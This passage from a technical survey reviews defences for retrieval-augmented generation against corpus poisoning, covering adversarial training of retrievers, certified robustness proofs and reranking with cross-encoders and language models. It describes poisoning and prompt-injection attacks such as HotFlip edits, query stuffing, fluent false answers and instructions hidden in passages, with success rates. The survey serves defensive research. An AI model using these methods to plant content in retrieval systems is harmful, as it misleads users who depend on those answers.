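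Kumar and colleagues count an attack as successful when a poison passage outranks the correct passage and also misleads the language model. With poison at 10% on Natural Questions, this rate was 0.101 for a retriever trained on clean data and 0.072 for the adversarially trained one. These rates come from only 69 queries, so the difference is seven successful attacks against five. At the other poisoning levels, the adversarially trained retriever had the higher rate. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates and query numbers.

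| Share of poison | Queries with poison among the candidates | Successes, clean training | Successes, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 2 | 3 |
| 10% | 69 | 7 | 5 |
| 20% | 139 | 4 | 9 |
| 30% | 190 | 10 | 13 |
| Total | 431 | 23 | 30 |

The adversarially trained retriever let through slightly more attacks overall. The difference could easily be chance, but the results don't suggest that the training helped. A second layer of the system, which removes passages while the language model is answering, brought the measured rate to zero in every setting tested.

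Recall@5 rose from 0.259 to 0.319 on the poisoned collection and from 0.282 to 0.301 on the clean one. Kumar and colleagues warn that the retriever may have memorised the relevant passages for its training queries. They computed recall on the full set of 1,000 queries, which is also the size of the whole dataset they built from Natural Questions, so the test may include training queries.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the retriever on NFCorpus, a medical collection. Attacks succeeded on about 17 of 2,481 queries (0.007), compared with about 20 (0.008) for the retriever trained on clean data. Both retrievers found the relevant passage in the top five for only about 2% of queries, so the comparison is weak evidence about other domains. The study excluded gradient-based attacks from the start.

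The results are weak partly because the task is difficult. A false version keeps the subject and most of the words of the true one, and a retriever scores passages by what they are about. To separate them by 0.2, the model has to encode the facts or detect traces of the rewriting. Kumar and colleagues also trained a text classifier solely to tell true passages from false ones. On Natural Questions it caught only 22% to 23% of the false passages, although 84% to 85% of the passages it flagged were false.

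### Separating ordinary error from boundary error

Adversarial training can harm ordinary ranking if the model becomes so cautious that it ignores useful signals. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (2023) addresses this by splitting a ranker's error under attack into two parts:

error under attack = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of document pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it ranks correctly but that an allowed edit could reverse. If a model misorders 10 of 100 pairs and an attacker can reverse 25 of the other 90, the natural error is 10%, the boundary error is 25% and the error under attack is 35%.

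The boundary error is hard to minimise directly because it depends on the worst possible edit. The method, called PIAT, instead minimises an upper bound based on how much the model's output changes when a document is edited. Its loss adds a penalty for such changes to the ordinary ranking loss. The ranking loss is still needed because a model that gave every document the same score would incur no penalty. The weight of the penalty sets the balance between search quality and robustness.

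Chen and colleagues use a finer distinction than relevant and irrelevant. If someone removes the key part of a relevant document, the rest is still closer to the topic than a random document. They therefore train the model to keep four kinds of document in order:

s(q, original) > s(q, key part shortened) > s(q, key part removed) > s(q, irrelevant)

They find the key part with the Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how much a part adds to the score, averaged over all combinations of the other parts. Suppose a document has two parts, which score 0.6 and 0.5 alone and 0.7 together. Deleting the first part lowers the score by only 0.2, because the second part still scores 0.5 on its own. The first part's Shapley value is 0.4, the average of the 0.6 it scores alone and the 0.2 it adds to the second part. The second part's value is 0.3, and the two values add up to the full score. RAGMask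 does not account for this kind of overlap.

Chen and colleagues also add documents in which 5% of the words are replaced to raise the score as much as possible. The loss trains the model to rank these below the original document but above the version without its key part. Treating them simply as negatives would teach the model that a document with a few replaced words is irrelevant, even if it still answers the query.

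The trained model was tested against four attacks that edit documents to raise their rank. Term spamming replaces words with words from the query, PRADA swaps in synonyms, PAT adds generated trigger text, and MCARA targets dense retrievers specifically. The table gives the percentage by which each attack lowered MRR@10, the average reciprocal rank of the first relevant document in the top ten. CertDR is the 2022 certified method for word substitutions.

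| Attack | Adversarial examples added to the training data | CertDR | PIAT | Counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term spamming | 13.5% | 12.4% | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| PRADA | 15.8% | 14.1% | 12.8% | 12.3% |
| PAT | 16.9% | 14.7% | 12.5% | 13.7% |
| MCARA | 19.2% | 17.3% | 14.8% | 16.1% |

PIAT and counterfactual training both did better than simply adding adversarial examples to the training data, by about three to four points. The comparison has no undefended model, so each method's gain over ordinary training is unknown. The attacks used to generate training examples for PIAT and the plain method are also unreported, so a good result may come from testing on those same attacks.

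Counterfactual training used none of the four test attacks, so its results are better evidence of transfer to unseen attacks. A second test measured how well a model could find the key passage within a document. Under MCARA, this measure fell by 10.4% for the undefended retriever, DPR, and by 8.0% for the trained model. Training also reduced the drop under the other three attacks by between a fifth and a quarter. Ordinary document retrieval stayed about the same, with an MRR@10 of 0.280 against 0.277.

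None of these tests measures corpus poisoning directly, because the attacks only edit existing documents. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* leaves defence against unseen attacks and faster creation of training examples to future work.

### Whether protection transfers to other attacks

Tamber and colleagues ran the most thorough test of transfer. They trained separate versions of a small E5 retriever against different kinds of manipulation, then attacked each version with every kind. They edited 291 irrelevant passages, three for each of 97 TREC queries, and counted a success when an edited passage ranked first among all 8.8 million MS MARCO passages. The attacks used each hardened model's own scores and, for HotFlip, its gradients, which makes the test harder than one that reuses existing adversarial passages.

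The attacker could make up to 512 edits to a passage. HotFlip succeeded with every passage on every version, and so did an attack that swaps in plausible words suggested by a language model, apart from a few single failures at some training strengths. The versions therefore differ in how many edits these attacks needed, and the table shows the averages at medium training strength. Crude edits are typos and deleted, duplicated or swapped words. Query stuffing needs no search, so its column gives the share of stuffed irrelevant passages that ranked first. nDCG@10 is an average over 12 ordinary test collections.

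| Trained against | Crude edits needed | HotFlip edits needed | Language-model swaps needed | Query stuffing ranks first | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63 | 16.2 | 33.9 | 4.3% | 0.570 |
| Crude edits | 161 | 20.3 | 38.5 | 3.5% | 0.574 |
| HotFlip swaps | 66 | 18.4 | 35.2 | 3.7% | 0.568 |
| Embedding shifts | 80 | 17.4 | 36.2 | 4.0% | 0.581 |
| Inserted sentences and queries | 64 | 16.0 | 33.9 | 1.7% | 0.570 |
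| Paraphrases | 62 | 16.1 | 34.1 | 3.9% | 0.573 |
| All except paraphrases | 163 | 24.2 | 44.0 | 1.3% | 0.577 |

Training against HotFlip hardly protected the retriever from HotFlip, raising the average from 16.2 edits to 18.4. Training on crude edits worked better even against HotFlip, including at the strongest settings (24.3 edits against 21.8 for HotFlip training). Tamber and colleagues do not explain this surprising result. Perhaps a single HotFlip swap during training is a poor substitute for a long search, while typos and shuffled words expose the model to a wider range of unusual text.

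Training against either edits or insertions gave little protection against the other. Training on inserted text cut the success of query stuffing by more than half but left the retriever as vulnerable to HotFlip as before. Training on embedding shifts, which many developers use to make language models robust, had little effect on query stuffing. Combining the methods gave the best overall protection and improved robustness to every attack.

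These gains matter little against an attacker who writes a new passage. MS MARCO passages average 56 words, so 24 edits fit easily, and the attacker could choose all of the words anyway. More edits take more computing time and leave less room for a message, but the added burden here is small. The low success rate of query stuffing also understates the risk, because the stuffed passages were otherwise irrelevant and had to rank first to count as successes, whereas a passage in fifth place still reaches a language model that reads the top five.

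Only the strongest HotFlip training noticeably lowered search quality, which reduced nDCG@10 to 0.563 from 0.570 without adversarial training. The combined version scored 0.577. Embedding shifts improved quality most. Small perturbations may keep the model from overfitting, which would help search without providing much security.

Rerankers gained more from the same training. Tamber and colleagues trained a 600-million-parameter cross-encoder based on Qwen3 to reorder the top 100 passages. HotFlip training lowered HotFlip's success rate from 97.9% of passages to 88.3% and raised the average number of edits it needed from 62 to 178. The strongest training on crude edits lowered their success rate from 94.2% to 30.2%, and HotFlip still needed 168 edits.

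It is unclear why rerankers benefit more. A cross-encoder processes the query and passage together, so it could learn whether a strange word in the passage is related to the query. But the reranker is also more than five times as large as the retriever and comes from a different base model, so the cross-encoder design may not be the cause.

Some adversarial training made the reranker more vulnerable to other attacks. Training on inserted text cut the rate at which query stuffing put an irrelevant passage first from 3.1% to 0.03%, but HotFlip then succeeded with every passage and needed only 52 edits. Training with the strongest embedding shifts raised the success rate of query stuffing from 3.1% to 4.9%.

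How effective a defence appears also depends on the attacker's budget. When Tamber and colleagues limited the crude-edit attack to a smaller search and at most 128 edits, adversarial training seemed to reduce its success much more than with the full budget. Pathmanathan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they ran HotFlip for longer on an undefended E5 model. An evaluation that stops early will overstate the protection from a training method that only slows the attack.

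### Untested combinations

The table lists the adversarially trained retrievers and the attacks used to test them. The measures differ between studies, so only the two numbers within a cell are comparable. "Word edits" are attacks that change an existing document without HotFlip.

| Retriever and training attack | HotFlip | Continuous-space attack | False rewrites by a language model | Query stuffing | Word edits |
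|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLM, continuous-space poison (Li, Lupart and colleagues) | untested | success down 7.9%, relative | untested | untested | untested |
| MiniLM, false rewrites (Kumar and colleagues) | untested | untested | 30 successes, 23 without the training | untested | untested |
| DPR, counterfactual documents (Chen and colleagues) | untested | untested | untested | untested | MCARA loss 8.0%, 10.4% without |
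| E5, HotFlip swaps (Tamber and colleagues) | 18.4 edits, 16.2 without | untested | untested | 3.7%, 4.3% without | 35.2 swaps, 33.9 without |
| E5, combined training (Tamber and colleagues) | 24.2 edits, 16.2 without | untested | untested | 1.3%, 4.3% without | 44.0 swaps, 33.9 without |

None of these studies tested a hardened retriever against GASLITE or approximate greedy gradient descent, attack optimisers that improved on HotFlip, so it is unknown how much protection would drop against a stronger, unseen optimiser. HotFlip succeeded with every passage on the combined E5 version, and a better optimiser would presumably need fewer edits.

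The tests also leave out attacks on a whole topic, which Ben-Tov and Sharif consider the realistic case. Tamber and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues attacked one query at a time. Li, Lupart and colleagues generated poisoned passages without knowing any queries, but they describe the results of adversarial training only for the version of the attack that imitates a single top-ranked document. A retriever that resists edits aimed at one query may still be vulnerable to a single passage aimed at the centre of a topic's queries.

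Ben-Tov and Sharif's simulation of a perfect attack places ideal vectors directly in the index, so it would help show what adversarial training changes. If the vectors still reached the top ten after training, the training would only have made suitable words harder to find, and a better optimiser could undo the gain. If they no longer did, the training would have changed the embedding space itself. The simulation needs no text search, so it would take far less compute than the training.

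## Certified robustness for text ranking

Researchers can only judge adversarial training by the attacks they try, and a better optimiser may always find a stronger one. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter the result, whatever method the attacker uses. It gives no assurance beyond that budget, so a proof for five changed words does not cover six.

A ranking without a certificate may still be safe, because most methods use bounds that overstate what an attacker can do. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) addresses this problem for a classifier that labels an item by a majority vote of its nearest neighbours. When the method cannot prove that a label is safe, it searches for an attack that changes it, and it reached a verdict for most test inputs. The certificates for text ranking include no such search,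 so the share of queries they certify is a lower limit on the share that are safe.

### Randomised smoothing

Checking every possible edit to a passage is infeasible, since a 58-word passage with ten synonyms for each word has about 10^60 versions. Randomised smoothing avoids this check by replacing the ranker's score with its average score over many randomly altered copies of the text. A small edit leaves many of the copies unchanged, which limits how much the average can change.

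Suppose a passage has ten words, and each copy shows two of them and masks the other eight, giving 45 possible copies. If the attacker changes one word, only the nine copies that show it change. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the average score over all copies can rise by at most 9/45 = 0.20. A passage with an average of 0.30 therefore cannot pass 0.50, and if the tenth-ranked passage has 0.55, the edited one stays out of the top ten. Changing two words affects 17 copies and raises the limit to 0.68, so the passage is no longer guaranteed to stay out.

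The argument assumes nothing about how the ranker works except that its scores have a fixed range. However, the ranker has to run many times on damaged text.

### CertDR and synonym substitution

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* introduced CertDR, the first certificate for neural text rankers. It covers attacks that replace words with synonyms from a fixed dictionary, and in the experiments the attacker may replace every word. A ranker has certified top-K robustness for a query if no document ranked below K can enter the top K under any allowed substitution. The order within the top K may still change.

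CertDR makes its random copies by swapping each word for one from a small set of its closest synonyms. A word and its synonym have overlapping sets, so a document and its edited version have many copies in common. Write o_j for the smallest overlap between the set of word j and the set of any of its synonyms, as a share of the set. If the attacker can replace E words, the smoothed score of document d can rise by at most

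o_d = 1 − o_1 · o_2 · … · o_E

where the product runs over the E words with the smallest overlaps. Write f̄ for the smoothed score and d_K for the document at rank K. The top K is certified if

f̄(q, d_K) − f̄(q, d_{K+1}) − max o_d > 0

where the maximum runs over all documents below rank K. No document below K has a higher starting score than d_{K+1}, so this one comparison covers all of them, even if the attacker edits several at once.

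If the attacker can replace two words with overlaps of 0.9, o_d is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. With smoothed scores of 0.72 at rank K and 0.50 at the next rank, the left side is 0.03 and the condition holds. If all 58 words of a passage had overlaps of 0.9, o_d would be 0.998 and no realistic gap between the two scores would be enough. Certification therefore depends on words with overlaps at or near 1, which either have no synonyms or have synonyms with almost the same sets. The bound is the best possible without further knowledge of the ranker, because for any smoothed score some ranker reaches it.

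Computing the exact average would require every possible copy, so CertDR estimates it from 1,000 copies. The certificate holds with 95% confidence after an allowance of 0.086 for sampling error. This allowance matches twice the error of 0.043 that Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives for a single estimate. The margin of 0.03 in the example would fail because it is smaller than the allowance, and confirming it would take about 8,200 copies per document.

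An ordinary ranker ranks the altered copies poorly. On MS MARCO documents, smoothing lowered the MRR@10 of a BERT-based ranker from 0.443 to 0.226. CertDR therefore trains the ranker on randomly altered documents, which raised MRR@10 to 0.364, about 18% below the score without smoothing.

Even after this training, CertDR certifies results for only a small share of queries. The table gives the percentage of 200 queries for which it certified the top K among 100 candidates. BM25 is the standard keyword-matching score.

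| K | BERT, documents | BERT, passages | BM25, passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 14.0% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 13.0% | 15.0% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

The share does not fall steadily with K because each certificate needs a wide gap between two particular neighbours in the ranking. The set of top five documents can be safe even if the fifth document could easily move up to fourth.

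In a test with PRADA, 91% of the attacked passages moved up the ranking of the undefended BERT ranker. Under CertDR, 57% did, counting only queries that CertDR had certified. These rises do not violate the certificate, because a passage can move from 80th to 40th place without entering the top K. On documents, the rate fell from 97% to 40%, but with K = 10 only six of the 200 queries were certified.

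The proof also assumes a fixed list of 100 candidates, selected by BM25 or another fast first-stage search. The guarantee does not cover edits that bring an outside document into the list.

### Masking words instead of swapping them

CertDR's proof fails if the attacker uses a word outside the dictionary. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RobustMask*, remove this restriction by masking random words, as in the ten-word example. The attacker may replace up to R of a passage's T words with anything. If each copy keeps k words, the share of copies that contain at least one changed word is

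Δ = 1 − C(T − R, k) / C(T, k)

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of T. The smoothed score can rise by at most Δ. For a 58-word passage, the limits are as follows.

| Share of words masked | Words kept | 1 word changed | 3 words changed | 17 words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 23 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 6 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

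Heavy masking gives stronger certificates but leaves the ranker little text to score. A certificate against changes to 17 words, about 30% of the passage, requires a score gap of 0.89 even when the ranker scores six unmasked words at a time.

Liu and colleagues report that RobustMask certifies more than 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to up to 30% of the text. They also report that it certifies the top ten for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR. The attack budgets differ, since CertDR lets the attacker replace every word but only with synonyms, while RobustMask allows any replacement for a limited number of words.

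The printed theorem divides its limit on how much an attacker can change a passage's score by the number of possible masks, which is about 10^16 for a 58-word passage with 23 words kept. This must be a mistake, since it would mean that an attacker could rewrite the whole passage and hardly change its score. The formula would certify nearly every query, so the published rates probably come from a different calculation.

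The other problem is more serious. Liu and colleagues multiply Δ by β, the average score of the masked copies that contain changed words, which lowers the limit. The true β depends on the words the attacker chooses, but Liu and colleagues estimate it from random positions in the original passage. An attacker picks words that score well, so β could be much higher than the estimate. Setting β to 1 gives a valid proof but would presumably lower the certified rates.

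RobustMask preserves search quality much better than CertDR. On MS MARCO passages, RobustMask with 60% masking lowered the BERT ranker's MRR@10 from 0.343 to 0.341, while CertDR lowered it to 0.319. BERT was pretrained to predict masked words, so it handles masked text better than text full of random synonyms.

Random masking also works as an empirical defence. On 2019 TREC queries, query stuffing pushed passages into the undefended BERT ranker's top ten in 93% of cases. That fell to 33% with 60% masking and 12% with 90% masking. The corresponding rates for PRADA were 79%, 33% and 24%. Both were existing attacks that changed at most 5% of the text, and neither was designed to beat random masking.

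The query-stuffing test does not match the certificate's budget. Liu and colleagues inserted the query at the start of the passage and cut the same number of words from the end, which shifted all the remaining words. The certificate compares texts position by position, so it would count this as a change to nearly the whole passage.

They averaged over 50 to 200 copies for ordinary ranking, and the results varied little within that range. The certificate needs many more copies, and they used up to 500,000 masked copies per example to check their estimate of β. They give no confidence level for the certificates, so readers cannot tell from the certified rates how often sampling error produced a false certificate.

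A dense retriever could do the same averaging with much less computation per query. An operator could store one average of the masked copies' vectors for each passage, much as RAGPart averages fragments, and search at normal speed. With 1,000 copies per passage, MS MARCO would require 8.8 billion encoder runs in advance. The certificate would still require a clear gap between the scores of the tenth- and eleventh-ranked passages out of 8.8 million.

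### Certificates for nearest-neighbour search

The closest published certificate for embedding search concerns images. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, add random noise to a query image many times and average the resulting embeddings. They prove that the nearest image in the collection keeps the right class, such as the same product, if the attacker's change to the query is smaller than

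r = 2σ · Φ⁻¹(1/2 + d / 8F)

σ is the strength of the noise, F is the maximum length of the encoder's output vectors, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The margin d is the distance to the nearest image of a wrong class minus the distance to the nearest image of the right class. With σ = 1, F = 1 and d = 0.4, r is about 0.25, enough to change one colour value of one pixel by a quarter of its range.

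The radius shrinks as F grows, so an encoder that can produce very long vectors gets almost no guarantee. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) uses the same principle for classification from a few examples. Smoothing a bounded function limits how quickly it can change, but the average again cannot be computed exactly.

Wu and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image for 99% confidence, which took about three minutes per image on one graphics card. The method still could not certify about 4% of the queries it had answered correctly, compared with 14% when it used 10,000 copies.

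RetrievalGuard assumes that the attacker alters the query and that the collection is clean, whereas in corpus poisoning the attacker adds passages to the collection and leaves the query unchanged. A single inserted item near the query makes the margin d negative, so the certificate no longer holds.

In *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) show that the majority vote in nearest-neighbour classification already provides a certificate against an attacker who adds, removes or modifies training examples. Suppose 9 of an item's 11 nearest neighbours carry the right label and 2 carry a wrong one. Three added examples can at worst replace three correct votes, which leaves 6 against 5, so the label stays the same wherever the attacker places them. The certificate does not keep the added examples out of the neighbours,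 though, and the neighbours are what a retriever returns.

### Why the proofs do not cover new passages

CertDR and RobustMask limit how far an edited document can rise above its own original score. An inserted passage has no original, so for a masking certificate it is equivalent to a passage in which every word has changed. The limit is then 1, the top of the score range.

No ranker that scores passages by their text alone can keep all inserted passages out. An attacker can copy the best genuine passage word for word, and the copy gets the same score as the original. An exact copy is harmless, but the attacker can then change a date or a name in it. Certified stability helps the attacker here, because it limits how much a small edit can lower a score as well as how much it can raise it. The more stable the ranker, the closer the false copy's score must stay to the original's. With 90% masking,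 for example, changing one word of a 58-word passage can lower its smoothed score by at most 0.10.

A certificate for insertions therefore has to make a different assumption about the attacker, such as a limit on the number of added passages. If a ranker scores each passage independently, adding N passages lowers each genuine passage by at most N places, so the first k − N genuine passages stay in the top-k. With five added passages, the best 15 genuine passages remain when k = 20, but none are guaranteed to remain when k = 5. The poison hit rate can be 100% in both cases.

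*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) offers a guarantee for the answering stage. It has the language model answer separately from small groups of retrieved passages and then combines the answers, so a few poisoned passages can affect only a few groups. The guarantee does not cover retrieval and assumes that most groups are clean.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, look at all groups of n passages among the K retrieved, choose the group closest to the majority, and give the language model an average of its embeddings. Their proof needs more than half of the groups to be free of poison:

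C(K − ε, n) > ½ · C(K, n)

where ε is the number of poison passages retrieved. In their main setting, K is 8 and n is 3, which gives 56 groups. One poison passage leaves 35 clean groups and the condition holds. Two leave 20, and it fails. If all five of PoisonedRAG's passages for a question were retrieved, the system would need at least 26 passages at this group size.

The result limits how far the averaged embedding can move, but it does not guarantee that the answer stays the same. On Natural Questions with the language model Mistral-7B, the average limit under the PoisonedRAG attack was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, which leaves room for a very different meaning. Tan and colleagues found that attacks on the answer succeeded 1% of the time in that setting, compared with 46% without a defence, but the proof does not guarantee this rate.

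Pathmanathan and colleagues' counting condition for RAGPart applies to retrieval, but it assumes that a single poisoned fragment in a group is harmless. No published certificate appears to guarantee that inserted free-text passages stay out of a dense retriever's top-k. Such a certificate would have to use information that the attacker cannot write into the passage, such as who added it, and assume a limit on how many sources the attacker controls.

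## Reranking with cross-encoders and language models

Adding a reranker can make poison passages harder to write, though no ranker that scores text alone can keep every inserted passage out. The dense retriever picks a shortlist, and the reranker, a slower model, examines each shortlisted passage more closely by processing it together with the query, then reorders the list. Many search systems already have a reranker because it improves ordinary results.

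*KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a typical pipeline for matching social media posts with the scientific papers they refer to. A dense retriever returns 50 candidate papers, a cross-encoder scores each one against the post, and the system ranks the papers by score and keeps the top five. Shortlists of 20 to 100 papers gave similar results, with 50 working best on the development data.

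### Two scores to satisfy

The reranker rescores the retriever's top N passages and keeps the k that score highest. A poison passage is kept only if the retriever ranks it in the top N and the reranker scores fewer than k of those passages higher.

An attack optimiser such as HotFlip alters a passage so that it lands near a query in the retriever's embedding space. A cross-encoder instead scores a passage by how its individual words relate to words in the query, so there is no particular reason to expect gibberish that fools the retriever to score well. Nie and colleagues add that rerankers tend to favour coherent passages that contain an answer, which optimised text usually lacks.

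However, reranking also loosens the first condition. Without reranking, a poison passage has to enter the retriever's top five to reach a language model that reads five passages. With a shortlist of 50, it can rank 40th and still reach the model if the reranker moves it into the top five. The poison hit rate at 5 after reranking can therefore exceed the retriever's hit rate at 5, but not its hit rate at 50.

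Most defences against poisoning lower ordinary search quality, while reranking usually raises it. *Out of Style* (2025) reports that a cross-encoder improved the results of two dense retrievers by an average of 7.4% for users' original queries and 16.6% for reworded ones. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models reorder the top 100 passages from BM25. On the 2019 TREC queries, the best model raised nDCG@10 from 0.506 to 0.746. The smallest Gemma-3 model, with one billion parameters, lowered it to 0.233, so the gain depends on the quality of the reranker.

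### A clean top five from a shortlist of fifty

Suppose the retriever returns 50 passages, five of them poison. The reranked top five is clean only if at least five of the 45 clean passages outscore every poison passage. Suppose also that one clean passage answers the question and scores 0.95, another partly answers it and scores 0.70, and three cover the same subject without answering it and score 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. The other 40 score lower.

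| Poison passages | Their reranker scores | Top five after reranking | Poison hit at 5 | Poison recall at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish optimised for the retriever | 0.02 to 0.10 | 5 clean | 0 | 0.0 |
| Unrelated text with the query copied in | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.33 | 4 clean, 1 poison | 1 | 0.2 |
| Fluent false answers | 0.84 to 0.93 | 1 clean, 4 poison | 1 | 0.8 |

Reranking offers limited protection against fluent false answers because developers train rerankers to prefer passages that seem to answer the question over passages that don't. When a collection has only one or two real answers to a question, any text that looks like another answer can take the remaining places in the results.

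The reranker also has to demote all five poison passages. If it demotes each one with 90% probability, independently of the others, the top five is clean in 0.9⁵ = 59% of cases and the poison hit rate is 41%. To reduce the hit rate to 5%, it would have to demote each passage with about 99% probability. Poison passages that resemble each other would tend to succeed or fail together, which would bring the 41% closer to 10%.

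Randomly shuffling the shortlist can lower the hit rate almost as much as reranking does. If five of the 50 shortlisted passages are poisoned, a shuffle puts at least one of them in the top five with probability 1 − C(45, 5) / C(50, 5), or 42%. But it puts the passage that answers the question there only one time in ten. A fall in the hit rate after reranking is therefore hard to interpret without the same reranker's clean nDCG@10.

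### Hit rates before and after reranking

Few studies report the poison hit rate both before and after reranking. In *SilentRetrieval*, which uses fluent poisoned passages, a small cross-encoder lowered the hit rate at 10 from 84.6% to 73.2%. An adaptive attack that also optimised the cross-encoder's score raised it to 79.4%.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, tested attacked documents in a complete product-search pipeline. A dense retriever searched Amazon listings, the language model Qwen3-8B reranked the top ten, and the same model then read the first five and recommended three products. For each of 200 queries, the attacker edited the listing that ranked tenth after reranking, which Qwen3-8B would not otherwise have read when choosing its recommendations. The table groups the seven attacks by how the added text was produced and averages the results within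 each group.

| Added text | Still in the retriever's top 10 | In the top 5 after reranking | Among the three recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings optimised with gradients (3 attacks) | 77.0% | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| A fixed instruction (1 attack) | 68.0% | 25.5% | 17.5% |
| Text that a language model wrote and refined (3 attacks) | 93.5% | 59.8% | 49.0% |

The reranker stopped almost all of the optimised strings. But these attacks optimised the text to influence the recommending model, not to match the query's vector, so the result is weak evidence about HotFlip passages written for a dense retriever. More surprisingly, the reranker moved most of the machine-written listings up into the top five (last row). In a separate test with a fixed set of ten listings, adding the reranker raised the share of attacked products among the recommendations by 16.5 points on average, and then cutting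 the list to five lowered it by only 4.6 points.

This study changed existing listings, so the original text still helped them rank. A newly inserted passage must reach the shortlist without that help, although query stuffing makes this easy when the attacker knows the query.

Nie and colleagues, who tested attacks closer to ordinary corpus poisoning, measured how much of a document's similarity to the query its best chunk retains. With 128-token chunks, the median was between 0.30 and 0.34 for PoisonedRAG and two other attacks, far below the 0.70 at which rerankers reliably promoted a chunk. A loss this large is odd for PoisonedRAG's black-box version, because a chunk containing the whole copied question should match that question at least as well as the full document does.

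They then built an attack that jointly optimises the retriever's score, the reranker's score and resistance to chunking. Its median was 0.81 at the same chunk size, and it succeeded substantially more often than the older attacks. The attacker needs either the ability to see reranker scores or an open model similar to the victim's reranker, which is easy to get when operators use popular public rerankers.

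### Cross-encoders

Research on fooling cross-encoders is older than most work on corpus poisoning. *BERT Rankers are Brittle* (2022) studied small additions that push low-ranked documents up and high-ranked ones down during reranking. The survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (2024) notes that the same few words kept appearing among these additions and worked on any document. *PRADA*, also from 2022, introduced a word-substitution attack that doesn't require access to the ranker's weights.

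More recent attacks need even smaller changes. In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) promoted documents with up to 91% success against BERT and monoT5 rerankers while changing fewer than two tokens per document on average. Those documents were already in the collection, and moving one up the list doesn't necessarily put it in the top five.

A reranker mostly adds work for an attacker who writes whole passages. In experiments by Tamber and colleagues, HotFlip needed about four times as many edits against the undefended reranker as against the undefended retriever, but it still succeeded with nearly every passage.

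Cross-encoders are also vulnerable to crude manipulation that needs no optimiser. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) copied the query into a random passage or added an unrelated sentence to a relevant one. They tested both manipulations on four cross-encoders and five dense retrievers, using the 2019 and 2020 TREC queries. The table shows what share of altered passages reached the top five, as a range across models, using the most successful variant for each model.

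| Models | Random passage with the query copied in | Relevant passage with an unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Five dense retrievers | 34% to 47% | 59% to 84% |
| Four cross-encoders | 43% to 61% | 88% to 97% |

The comparison that makes the cross-encoders look weaker than the retrievers is unfair, because the retrievers ranked each altered passage against the whole collection, while the cross-encoders ranked it against only the 100 passages that BM25 returned. A reranker in a real pipeline faces a similarly short list, so the cross-encoder column is still a reasonable guide to how rerankers handle a stuffed passage that has been shortlisted. Larger models were not reliably safer. MonoT5-large, with 770 million parameters, let through nearly as many stuffed passages as monoT5-base, with 220 million.

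The results in the second column are harder to call failures of the reranker, because a passage that answers the question is still relevant in the ordinary sense even if it also contains an advertisement or a lie. Tamber and Lin had GPT-4o write relevant passages from scratch and added an unrelated sentence to each. When the passages were about 200 words long, the four cross-encoders ranked between 25% and 56% of them above every genuine passage on the shortlist.

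### Language models that score one passage at a time

A language model can also act as a reranker. In the simplest method, pointwise ranking, the model rates each passage's relevance to the query separately, and the system sorts the passages by rating. Because the model rates one passage at a time, a poison passage can't make it ignore the others, but it can still influence its own rating.

Tamber and Lin tested two language models as relevance judges, which grade passages from 0 to 3 and so do the same job as pointwise rerankers. Query stuffing, the easiest attack on cross-encoders, barely worked. GPT-4o gave at most 0.2% of the stuffed random passages a grade of 2 or more. Adding an unrelated sentence to relevant passages worked much better. GPT-4o graded 95% to 99% of these passages 2 or more, depending on the variant, and Llama 3.1 8B did the same for 59% to 71%.

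GPT-4o was thus harder to fool with the query alone but easier to fool with good text that contains something bad. This makes it suitable for defending against query stuffing, but not against PoisonedRAG's false answers. With a more careful prompt, the judges rejected more hateful additions but still accepted some.

Instructions hidden in a passage seem to lower its relevance score somewhat when the reranker scores each passage separately. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) added one attacker-controlled passage to BM25's top 100 and tested four rerankers, including Qwen3-Reranker, which is built on a language model. A passage with only relevant content reached the top five 99.9% of the time. Adding explicit instructions lowered this to about 67%, but working the same intent into fluent text raised it to 89%. The four rerankers differed by less than three percentage points in each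 case, so a pointwise language model offered no visible advantage over a conventional cross-encoder.

### Language models that compare passages

Language models usually rank better when they can compare candidates. In pairwise ranking, the model chooses the better of two passages, and a sorting algorithm builds the full order from these choices. In setwise ranking, the model picks the best of a small group. In listwise ranking, it reads the whole list and writes out a new order. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) describes the product recommendation system it attacks as using listwise ranking.

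All three methods put the attacker's text in the same prompt as the competing passages and the ranking instructions. Language models don't reliably separate the operator's instructions from instructions inside a passage, so a poisoned passage can try to direct the ranking itself, which is a form of prompt injection. A cross-encoder that only outputs a score doesn't have the same weakness.

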